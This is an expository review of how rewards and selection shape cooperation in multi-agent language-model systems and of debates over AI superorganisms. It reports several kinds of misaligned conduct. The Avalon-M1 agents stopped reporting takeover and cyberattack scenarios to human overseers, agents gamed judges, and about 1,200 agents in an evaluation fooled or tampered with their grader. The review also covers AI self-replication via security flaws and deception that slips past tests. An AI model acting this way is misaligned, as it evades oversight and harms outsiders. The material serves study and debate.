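The safest measure is an agent's marginal contribution, which is the team's total payoff minus what it would have been without that agent's contribution. In the example this is 2 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. The push towards cooperation is then 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, ten times as strong as with the team's average. Even if the program compared these scores only among teammates, the push would be 2 × 0.225 = 0.45, because agents could outscore their teammates only by helping the team more.

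Rewarding each agent for its contribution to the team works only if the calculation of that contribution removes everything the agent did. Suppose a team earns 1 if anyone submits the right answer, and one agent finds it and tells the others, who submit it too. If the calculation removes only that agent's own submission, the team still succeeds and the agent's contribution appears to be zero. If the agent had kept the answer to itself, its contribution would have been 1. Agents would then learn to withhold answers, as they did with individual rewards. If the calculation also removes the message, the team fails without the agent, so the agent gets full credit whether or not it shared the answer.

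Removing a message properly takes a lot of compute because the team has to run again without it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) aims to train each agent on its marginal contribution, including in teams that pass text along a chain, where every later agent may respond to what an earlier one wrote. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages an agent's marginal contribution over all possible sets of teammates. Ten agents can form 1,024 different sets, counting the empty one, so researchers usually approximate the value. Zhang and colleagues' measure of influence is an approximation that takes little compute, but a misleading message can be just as influential as a helpful one. The reward for the final answer partly corrects for this.

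Another approach is to learn how much credit each agent deserves. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one method in which a language model judges each agent's contribution after reading the team's whole conversation, and another in which a language model writes the scoring formula. If the judge rewards messages that merely look useful, agents can gain by writing them, and so compete again, now for the judge's approval. The survey of orchestration traces warns that when the judge and the agents come from the same family of models, they can drift together until the judge's rewards carry no information.

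Extra rewards for teamwork can fail in a similar way. According to the same survey, a simple bonus for running sub-agents in parallel can teach the lead agent to start sub-agents that do nothing useful. Moonshot added another reward term to Kimi's training to counter this.

A more modest way to find out which agents helped is to compare several runs of the same task. In *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026), the agents' weights stay fixed and only their written skills change. The method runs a team several times on the same question, compares what each agent did across the runs, and revises the skills that seem to have caused failures. When the researchers planted harmful skills in the team's library, the method identified all of them and brought the team's score back to that of a clean library. An older method, which judged each run by itself, credited a harmful skill for successes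 it was present for but didn't cause, and the team ended up worse than it started.

A program can also compare each agent only with agents that do the same job. Different roles tend to earn different rewards, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* reports that comparing them all with one average can make training unstable. Using a separate average for each agent kept training stable where the standard method failed, and improved results on mathematics tasks by 5.6%. Gardner makes a similar point about comparing wasps only with others of their own sex. Comparing agents within roles needn't restart competition inside a team, because a reviewer is scored against other reviewers, not against the programmer it works with.

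### A team trained as a company

Developers have disagreed about whether such refinements are necessary. Moonshot left Kimi's sub-agents out of training partly because it was unclear how to assign them credit. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, instead trained every agent on the same score. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, gives them roles and can fire them. All of them run on one model with 120 billion parameters. The training program added up everything the team earned before a deadline, compared the total with the totals from 15 other attempts at the same task, and applied the resulting score to everything that any member wrote.

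The method worked for teams of up to nine agents on tasks lasting more than five hours. After training, teams of up to eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 percentage points over all 16. The largest gain was on a test of olympiad proofs, where the score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. But most of the average gain came from using more compute. A single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole team achieved about four-fifths of that gain, and eight agents working independently did about as well as the team when a selector chose among their answers. The team's main advantage was that it took only about a third as long as the single agent.

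The agents also became more helpful to one another. A specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in 10% of team runs early in training and in nearly 60% by the end. The share of teams in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The growing use of specialists is weaker evidence of cooperation, because the program penalised teams that hired fewer than they were allowed.

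To see whether this cooperation carried over to games where each agent had its own payoff, Zarov and colleagues tested versions of the model from different stages of training. In one game, agents contributed about half of what they had to a common pool at training step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half at step 200, the end of training. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

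In another game, eight agents each chose between a safe payoff and a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share choosing to cooperate fell from 98% to 56%. In their reasoning, the agents showed more concern about what the others might do, but they didn't use more openly selfish language. Rewarding the team's total therefore didn't produce a general tendency to put the group first, and the agents cooperated most reliably when something enforced cooperation.

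Training also changed how the agents dealt with people outside the team. In three test scenarios they could join a cyberattack, take control from human overseers or sign a false safety report. They almost always refused, but they became less likely to report the problem to the responsible humans. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent reported it in 77% of runs at step 50 and in none at the end of training. In the takeover scenario, reporting fell from every run to at most 7% of runs. In the safety-report scenario, it fell by almost half and then largely recovered.

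Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though their experiments can't confirm this. One would expect the same from Wilson's Monopoly tournament. But the agents did not become more hostile to other teams. In a two-team game, the share of resources they spent on harming the other team fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to around 10%. They kept most of what they saved or gave it to their own team, and never put more than 1% into a pool that benefited both teams.

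## Experiments with selection among language-model agents

Training changes one model step by step, but agents can also spread because people copy the ones that seem to work. Several experiments simulate this copying with language models. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that plays games for them.

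### Five hundred users who copy one another

The assistants played three games of 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, each contributor gives up 1 unit, which the game doubles and divides equally among the group. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group gives up 1. In the resource game, each player harvests either a restrained share of a stock that regrows or twice that much. Players see only how many of the others cooperated in the previous round.

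Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies. Each model was prompted for either a "Collective" strategy, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", or a "Selfish" one. The model described its strategy in words and then turned the description into code. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each game, for a total of 9,216 across the three models.

In every generation, the simulation put users into random groups until each user had played four games. Each user then compared scores with one other random user and sometimes copied that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying was 50% when the scores were equal and 73% when the other user's score was higher by the largest possible margin. The researchers assumed that users can't see one another's code, so a user who copied received a new strategy of the same kind. The model and the instruction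 each also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random.

The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs for each game and group size. Welfare is the total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the worst possible outcome and 100% is the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
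| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, cooperation collapsed in all three games. Even the 23% score in the collective risk game is no better than the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody contributed. A group without contributors scores above zero because the worst outcome is to fall one contributor short.

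### Why cooperation lasted in groups of four

The researchers think small groups probably did better in the public goods and resource games because of group selection. Sometimes all four members of a random group use the Collective instruction. If such groups do much better than the others, the instruction can spread even though its users do worse than Selfish users in mixed groups.

The simplest form of this explanation fails for the public goods game, where *b* is 2 and *c* is 1. Random groups have an *F* of 1/*n*, so in groups of four *bF* is 0.5, which is less than *c*. If Collective users always contributed and Selfish users never did, selection within groups would be three times as strong as selection between groups.

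Mutation couldn't keep the Collective share at the 40% in the table. A contributor would earn half a unit less per round than a non-contributor, which is a quarter of the range of possible scores, so under the study's rules for copying and mutation the Collective share would settle at about 2%.

But many of the strategies were conditional. Gemini's Collective strategies for this game were closest to a rule of cooperating only if all three other players had cooperated in the previous round. If four players follow that rule and start by cooperating, each earns 40 units over 20 rounds. If one of the four instead never contributes, cooperation ends after the first round, and that player earns 21.5 while the other three earn 20.5 each. The defector still earns more than its groupmates, but it would have earned almost twice as much by cooperating.

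In random groups of four, these conditional cooperators gain on defectors once they make up about 30% of the population. In groups of 64, where the rule requires all 63 others to cooperate, they need to make up more than 95%. More forgiving rules are easier to exploit. The Collective strategies of Claude and GPT were closer to a rule of cooperating if at least one other player had done so. A defector in a group with three such players earns 50 units, but would earn 40 by cooperating.

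The researchers are probably right about the public goods game, in Price's sense. Within any group, those who contribute less earn more, so selection can favour contributors only through differences between groups. Random sorting alone would not have made those differences large enough. They were probably large enough because the same four players met for 20 rounds and many stopped cooperating when others stopped. If so, cooperation should collapse in groups of four when the game has only one round.

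In the resource game, a player also gains much less by defecting in a small group. If three members of a group of four always take the restrained share and the fourth always takes double, the stock shrinks, and over 20 rounds the fourth earns only about 15% more than it would by taking the restrained share. In a group of 64, always taking double nearly doubles a player's earnings.

The researchers also varied two assumptions. In one test, each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, so a Collective user was less likely to meet only other Collective users. The Collective shares in groups of four barely changed, at 40%, 19% and 54%, so cooperation didn't depend on a few users being lucky in all their groups. The theory predicts this, since playing more games changes neither *F* nor the average payoff of each type.

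The other test varied how strongly a difference in scores affected copying. The table shows the Collective share in groups of four, with welfare in brackets.

| Game | Selection a quarter as strong | Standard selection | Selection four times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 53% (71%) | 40% (65%) | 18% (49%) |
| Collective risk | 26% (67%) | 18% (57%) | 24% (56%) |
| Shared resource | 61% (83%) | 56% (91%) | 12% (94%) |

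If users ignored scores when copying, the Collective share would average 50%, because mutation changes the instruction equally often in each direction. The 40% in the public goods game is therefore a sign that selection worked against the Collective instruction even in small groups. Stronger selection lowered the share further. The Collective instruction seemed to succeed in small groups partly because selection was too weak to remove it.

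The labels are also a poor guide to behaviour. When selection was strongest in the resource game, Gemini's Selfish strategies made up 87% of the population, yet welfare reached 94%. In small groups, those strategies preserved the stock well enough even when everyone used them.

Mutation explains more of the result in groups of 64. When almost nobody contributes, a conditional strategy loses little more than its first-round contribution. Under the study's rules, mutation alone could keep a strategy with such a small disadvantage at about a fifth of the population. So the 11% of users who were still Collective in the public goods game are not evidence that much cooperation survived, and welfare was only 4%.

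### Repeated games between two players

Conditional strategies work best in pairs, where a player can withhold cooperation from a defector without hurting anyone else. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had language models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated selection among them. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models and three styles of prompt. Each population had 12 agents with aggressive, cooperative or neutral instructions, and selection continued until one kind had taken over.

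When populations started with equal numbers of cooperative, aggressive and neutral agents, cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents won most often in the other two. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned 1.08 points per round against cooperative ones, which earned 1.07 in the same games. Two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3 points each, so defectors gained almost no advantage over their partners and missed out on most of what they could have earned.

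Cooperation was less secure when agents made mistakes. Zúñiga Bolívar also ran games in which each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. In these games, when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. If selection had made no difference, they would have taken over in 67%.

Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why these results look so much better than those for hundreds of agents. Group size probably explains much of the difference, since the larger study also found much more cooperation in groups of four than in groups of 64. In a large group, an agent that stops contributing in order to punish one defector also hurts all the cooperators.

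### A control without selection

Cooperation can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to selection. In a 2024 experiment on models that are now old, Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents play a donor game, in which one agent can give up resources so that another receives more. After each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and then wrote their own. Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, those on GPT-4o became less generous, and those on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement.

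A model wrote each new strategy afresh, so it could have tended to write more generous strategies than the ones it had just read. Generosity would then have risen even if the six survivors had been chosen at random. Price's equation separates this tendency from selection, but the experiment measured only their sum. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged this limitation.

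The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows how much the missing control can matter. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in their neutral condition, which had no selection, and by 57 points in the market that fined agents for wrong answers. Someone who saw only the second result would credit selection with the whole rise, though up to half of it might have happened anyway. In the market that charged for text, accuracy fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the neutral condition, so comparing only start and finish would have understated the effect of selection.

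These comparisons are rough because rewording had fewer chances to change prompts in the market with fines, which created only about 19 new agents per run, compared with 48 in the neutral condition. Still, the control changed one conclusion. Agents in the market with fines wrote longer answers at the end than at the start, but not significantly longer than agents in the neutral condition, so the researchers couldn't attribute the increase to selection.

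A similar control for the donor game would let six randomly chosen agents survive each generation. If generosity still rose among the Claude agents, the way the model tends to write strategies would explain at least part of the original result. The simulation of 512 users largely avoids this problem because its models wrote all their strategies before selection began, and copying never changed their wording.

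### Play between copies of one model

In the collective-risk experiment by Huynh and colleagues, how reliably copies of one model cooperated depended on the model. The players saw the rules and the history of contributions. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, but six copies of GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 70% of games and six copies of Qwen3-235B in only 2%. Each Qwen group would have succeeded if its members had repeated their previous contributions in the last round.

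Copies of Grok 4.20 always reached the target but kept contributing afterwards. They earned an average of 5 units each, compared with 20 for the Gemini copies and 10.9 for the Qwen copies. If whole single-model groups reproduced in proportion to these payoffs, the Gemini groups would spread fastest. Selection among individual agents favoured Qwen when the whole population was one mixed group. At moderate and high risk, it switched to favouring Gemini once the population reached seven or eight agents. Players were then split among groups, so one that caused its own group to fail could do worse than players in other groups.

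Replacing one member could also make a successful group of copies fail. When one Qwen agent replaced one of six Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents tended to pay exactly their share, so a single missed payment left the group short.

To test whether agents behave differently when they know that their partners are copies, an experiment has to keep the partners the same and change only what the agents are told about them. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) does this in a repeated public goods game. In one part, each model plays with three other instances of itself, and only some of the prompts identify the other players as the same model. Agents are also told to put the common good first, told to put their own payoff first, or given neither instruction.

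Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for favouritism in settings closer to real work, such as a lead agent dealing with a distressed sub-agent. They tested whether five models acted as if they cared about other models' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted this way more towards instances of their own model family than towards other families. Cassel and colleagues caution that this behaviour might have other causes.

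Agents that favour their own model family would resemble animals that help relatives, but only for traits that depend on the weights. If an agent prompted to skim and a careful agent run on the same model, and teammates help both equally for that reason, this favouritism does nothing to stop the skimming prompt from spreading.

### Groups that compete with one another

Agents can also side with groups that are unrelated to their weights. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points over ten rounds. When one group was richer, members of the poorer group didn't leave on their own initiative, even if moving was free. But agents running on weaker models often moved if the richer group invited them.

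Such loyalty would limit migration and so help differences between groups last. But it would also keep a successful group from attracting new members, which is one way its habits could spread. The experiment did not include reproduction, so it can't show which effect would be stronger.

Competition can also change how agents act without any selection. According to the theory of super-additive cooperation, repeated interaction and competition between groups together sustain cooperation inside groups, though neither does so reliably on its own. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* examines this idea in a large prisoner's dilemma tournament. All the agents run on the same model with the same prompt, so selection has no inherited differences to act on, and any increase in cooperation when groups compete is a response to the agents' situation.

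Other studies add copying within or across groups. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups of agents that shared restaurant bills. Each agent could order a cheap meal, or an expensive one at the others' expense. Some agents were instructed to punish those who ordered expensive meals, and others to punish anyone who failed to punish. Agents could switch to the strategy of a higher earner. Explicit punishment strengthened cooperation, as Boyd and Richerson's mathematical model had predicted. But the researchers wrote the punishing strategies into the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would have invented punishment on their own.

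If whole groups did compete, the most altruistic wouldn't always win. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated populations that share a fishery, copy successful members and agree on norms. When fish grew back slowly, populations of larger models lasted longer if they started out altruistic. Some altruistic populations of smaller models caught too little and starved. In a version without language models, a mixed population did best when fish were plentiful.

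*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of group selection on prompts. According to Huynh and colleagues' summary, prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals and stayed prosocial when it acted on groups. This agrees with the theory and with Waibel's mixed teams of robots, which turned to the group's task when the algorithm selected whole teams.

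Most of the other experiments copy one agent at a time. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, for example, prompts spread through networks of 50 GPT-4o agents. Cooperation lasted for 100 generations in every network, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) found that selection consistently favoured cooperation among simulated hunter-gatherers, and that agents with universal or reciprocal morals survived most reliably. Neither result shows what happens when an operator copies a complete team with its roles, prompts and memory.

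Copying between teams could also reduce the differences that selection between teams depends on. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jaques, 2026) studied language models that chose when and from whom to copy skill files. When the models exchanged skills, the population converged on fewer independent discoveries, and the models did no better than independent learners at the same cost. If all teams draw on the same few discoveries, V_B for those skills shrinks, however well the operator judges the teams.

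Willis, Zúñiga Bolívar, Pilgrim, and Vallinder and Hughes have all simulated copying, but none of them let whole teams reproduce while measuring defection within the teams. Such an experiment would need many teams whose members differ, and a record of which prompts and notes each new team inherited. Researchers could then calculate both parts of Price's equation directly. They could also plant a defector in an evolved team and let the members again compete with each other to be copied. If the defector spread, the team's cooperation would have depended on the operator's copying rule, but if the other members stopped it, the team would have evolved some policing of its own.

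## Whether AI populations outside the laboratory would become superorganisms

An experimenter can choose one rule for copying agents and keep it for a hundred generations. Outside the laboratory, developers, customers and sometimes the agents themselves influence which agents are copied, and they don't all follow the same rule.

Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that an unregulated market would fill with superorganisms. The argument is about whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do almost any job a person can.

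### Why copies might sacrifice themselves

An emulation is software, so its operator can easily copy it, save its state at any moment and delete it. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Biologists usually define a superorganism as a group whose members don't compete with each other. The two definitions overlap, because a member that accepts deletion isn't competing to leave copies.

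A group of emulations would be much more productive if its members accepted deletion. An operator could save an emulation at its most alert, give each short task to a fresh copy, and delete that copy to free the computer for the next one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The operator could also train thousands of copies in different ways, build the next generation from the best, and delete the rest. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape this treatment.

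Selection acts on emulations through the market for computers. As long as emulations earn more than they cost to run, someone will make more of them, until wages fall to the price of the hardware. A lineage with even a modest advantage can then outbid the others until they can no longer afford to run. A country could ban self-sacrificing emulations, but Shulman thought that economies based on emulations might double in size within weeks, so a country with a ban would soon fall behind one without it.

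An emulation's willingness to accept deletion could rest on a view of survival that many philosophers share. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. An emulation that expected to survive in this way might regard replacement by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening.

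Copies of one emulation start with the same loyalties, but different experiences could change them. Shulman proposes testing a saved copy thoroughly, using it as a template, and replacing every working copy with a fresh one after a short time. Suppose each hour of work carries a 0.1% chance of changing a copy's loyalties. After a thousand hours without resets, about 63% would have changed. With a reset every ten hours, the share would never go much above 1%. Changed copies would also never be copied themselves, so changes couldn't build up as they do in a lineage of cells. But every copy would share any flaw in the template.

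### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who had written about emulations since the 1990s, disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson observed that successful organisms and organisations enforce shared values mostly on small scales. A firm, for example, is more united than a nation. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may also diverge, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. Even parts that share exactly the same values can coordinate poorly.

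Hanson also thought that relying on one template would slow innovation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and it may be hard to combine that knowledge in one mind. The copy that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

Most of the gains Shulman described could come from contracts and property rights instead of loyalty. A new copy could start life under an agreement that it will stop running when it can no longer pay its way. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from other lineages, and extending those rights to dealings among copies would take little extra effort. Hanson accepted that employers would probably use many copies of one highly trained emulation, and that such copies would coordinate somewhat better than unrelated workers. That might make organisations somewhat larger, but it gives no particular reason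 to expect superorganisms the size of a civilisation.

### What carries over to today's agents

Copying is as easy and exact for AI agents as in Shulman's scenario, but there is much less need for the agents to sacrifice themselves. An AI instance normally stops when its job ends, and nobody needs its consent, so operators can already do much of what Shulman described. This weakens the claim that selection would favour self-sacrificing lineages, because a lineage gains no advantage from accepting deletion if its rivals accept it too.

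Resets carry over only partly, because the notes that instances leave for later ones can drift while the weights stay fixed. To get the full effect of a reset, an operator would also have to restore the team's memory to an approved version, which would erase what the team had learned since.

Hanson's worry about merging what copies learn applies less to AI agents, because they can pool their findings as text, though skills that depend on changes to the weights are harder to combine. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its agents had reached a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how the agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones.

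Hanson's doubt about coordination has held up better. Prompts can give instances with identical weights opposing aims. Even copies of one model with the same prompt can fail to coordinate, as the Qwen3-235B groups did in Huynh and colleagues' games.

The largest difference between Shulman's emulations and today's AI agents is economic. The emulations earn wages and bid for hardware, so a productive lineage can expand by itself. Today's agents mostly use money and computers that belong to people, and their lineages expand when people choose to run them. Shulman's conclusion therefore depends on what people choose and whether they stay in control.

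### Breeding or natural selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) started the current dispute by arguing that people's choices offer little protection. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will tend to win. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision will also lose to companies that delegate more. On this argument, as firms and armed forces copy whatever succeeds, the agents that spread will increasingly deceive people and seek power, even if nobody set out to build them that way.

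"Selfish" here means selfish towards people, so agents could cooperate perfectly with one another and still be selfish. In the lecture slides *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), Hendrycks argues that the usual explanations of animal altruism, including reciprocity, kin selection and group selection, don't apply to AI and may even backfire. For instance, advanced AI would gain nothing by returning people's favours. Group selection suggests another reason for concern, since it explains why individuals help members of their own group, and people might not belong to the agents' group.

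Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's three conditions can't support Hendrycks's conclusion, because dog breeding meets them too. Breeders made many dogs gentle by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. That doesn't make them safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. But if the people doing the selecting want obedience, competition alone is no reason to expect selfishness. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they ever reproduced and competed without supervision.

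In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" settings, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises from an open environment. In ecosystem settings, even very simple self-copying programs reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and deception. Müller and colleagues think current research is pushing AI towards such settings. They warn of a new major transition, a change in the units of evolution like the one from single cells to multicellular organisms.

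Müller and colleagues also doubt that the comparison with domestication is reassuring. Boudry quotes and answers their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* One is that many people can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A developer may select for obedience, but a platform that uses the model may then select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers with different tastes bred the traditional varieties of crops, and that nobody would call that blind selection. Müller and colleagues also argue that farmers bred animals for traits that hardly affect control, such as the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess programs now far outplay every human but have not become harder to control.

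In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded that breeding can fail even while people control it. Developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but it would occur about ten times a day in a model that performs ten million tasks daily. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or spread to other machines by exploiting security flaws. A deceptive system with such abilities could turn a breeder setting into an ecosystem.

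In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that breeders have always judged animals by what they could see. Boudry also argues that deception, in the biological sense, must benefit the deceiver's reproduction, and that a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. The last claim is too strong, because if developers keep the models or prompts that score best, any that fool the test will leave more descendants. Boudry is right that developers usually select against deception when they notice it, so the main danger is deception they miss.

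AI systems might also direct their own evolution, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason why they would do so with less foresight than human breeders. But foresight helps only if the system aims at the right thing. In Lo and Zhao's model, an agent generates variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. When the test measures the wrong thing, trying more variants leads the agent to the wrong behaviour faster, while its measured performance keeps improving.

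Despite these disagreements, both sides support strict controls on self-replicating agents, and Boudry would ban their release.

### What the dispute implies for teams

The two sides disagree about who selects the agents, but whether superorganisms result also depends on whether the selector copies agents individually or as a group. Applying either position to teams is an inference from multilevel selection theory, and neither side makes it.

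If people still choose which agents get copied, they can create united teams overnight by copying only whole teams, much as Muir bred hens by selecting whole cages. Domestication could therefore produce something like a superorganism faster than natural selection would. As with the hens, though, the unity might not last once people stop selecting whole teams.

If agents escaped control, nobody would ensure that teammates left equal numbers of copies. The parasites that evolve in simple digital ecosystems suggest that conflict would be common. But an agent could easily form a united group by copying itself exactly onto many machines, because its teammates would be clones, like the cells in a young body. How long the group stayed united would depend on how quickly the copies changed and whether other lineages could join.

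Attempts to delete such agents could make their groups more cooperative. Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that imperfect containment selects for agents that can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If cooperating helped agents evade deletion, containment would favour cooperative groups too. Boudry still expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a permanent victory for the agents.

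Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to check whether an AI system has the ingredients of evolution, such as the ability to start new instances and pass on changed prompts or memories. They also propose that developers keep records of how these prompts and memories are passed down. If the records included team membership, researchers could use them to see whether agents were spreading individually or in groups, and to estimate both parts of Price's equation for real populations.

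### When markets select whole teams

Rana and Singh list market performance among the selection pressures on AI. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends Price's equation to companies that employ both people and AI agents. Companies are the groups, and their routines serve as genes. The equation has one term for selection between companies and separate terms for selection among the people and among the AI agents inside them. Other terms link people's success to the performance of AI agents, and vice versa.

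These linking terms don't follow from Price's arithmetic, which pairs each individual's trait with its own number of copies. They are still a useful reminder that a manager may be promoted because of an agent's work, or may keep an agent because it makes the manager look good. Harré proposes rules to align such interests with the company's, including penalties that increase with repeated offences. In a population of agents, these would be a form of policing.

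Customers select whole teams when they buy a finished product and can't see which agent did what. For example, someone who orders a survey of a thousand reports compares surveys and prices, so a supplier whose agents only skim the reports will tend to lose the contract. Customers select single agents when they pick them from a marketplace or pay each one for its own output. Developers select components when they adopt a model or skill file because it did well in a test of one agent working alone. Selection between teams is then weak, even if every component ends up in a team.

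A supplier can also reverse the effect of its customers' choices by the way it copies its own agents. Suppose the two groups with 80% and 20% cooperators are rival suppliers, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. If customers' orders determine only how many copies of each whole team run, one round of competition raises the cooperators' share by 3 percentage points. If each supplier instead keeps its team the same size and copies agents according to their individual scores, one round lowers the share by about 1.3 points. Three rounds of internal copying would more than cancel one round of competition between suppliers. A company that replaces agents every week but wins or loses contracts once a year could therefore be selecting for defectors even when customers favor cooperative teams.

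It also matters what companies copy from one another. Hendrycks expects companies with weaker designs to copy stronger ones, and Boudry and Friederich note that firms constantly recombine one another's ideas. If a company copies a rival's whole team, the team has reproduced. If it copies only the fastest agent, without the reviewer that caught that agent's mistakes, selection favours speed but not the teamwork that made it useful.

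Even a market that selects whole teams rewards only what affects their success. Boudry and Friederich give air travel as an example of competition that improved safety. Passengers avoid airlines with bad records, and accidents can lead to ruinous lawsuits, though regulation also helped. The people an AI team puts at risk may not be its customers and may be unable to sue. A team that gathers data by overloading a stranger's website may deliver a cheaper survey, and its customer may never find out how it got the data.

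### Why a united group may be dangerous

Selection between groups favors whatever helps one group outcompete others, including harming outsiders. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, mentions chimpanzees that attack other communities. Shulman gives a more extreme example, in which a surprise attack would destroy an enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Individuals who valued their own lives would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace the lost members on captured hardware and might regard the losses as routine.

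AI agents can cooperate on a large scale in ways their operator didn't intend, including to harm an outsider. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a capability evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This doesn't show that selection between teams caused the behaviour.

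Unity can also remove checks that protect outsiders. Three independent reviewers that each miss a tenth of harmful plans would all miss the same plan only once in a thousand, but three copies that miss the same plans would let one in ten through. Members may also stop reporting one another, as the agents trained by Zarov and colleagues did in some scenarios.

But internal conflict is a poor remedy. An agent that skims reports makes its team's survey worse without protecting anyone outside the team. A reviewer that approves everything to raise its own score endangers everyone who relies on the product. Competition inside a group may also reward agents for deceiving teammates, and the same skill could work on people.

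United groups have safety advantages too. Developers can test one template and learn something about every copy, although they may miss rare failures. Shulman suggests that rival countries could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams of copies that each side trusts. Regular resets would keep the inspectors from drifting or carrying military secrets home. The same methods could also provide a permanent dictatorship with perfectly loyal police.

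Operators can use a reviewer that runs on a different model and reward it for accurate reports, whether or not those reports please the team. Such a reviewer can disagree with its teammates without defecting, because it doesn't free-ride on their work.

### When a lineage gains by helping people

Lo and Zhao's model shows why outsiders have to reward help selectively. The model follows lineages of AI instances. Each instance either puts all its resources into making more copies or spends a fraction *c* of them on helping people. A thriving human population can support every lineage, so general benefits to people give no advantage to the lineage that provided them. People must favour the instances that helped. Suppose they reward a helpful instance with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, and the reward is worth *B* times an instance's normal output. Selection favours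 lineages that always help if

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*

Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's rewards in the place of relatedness.

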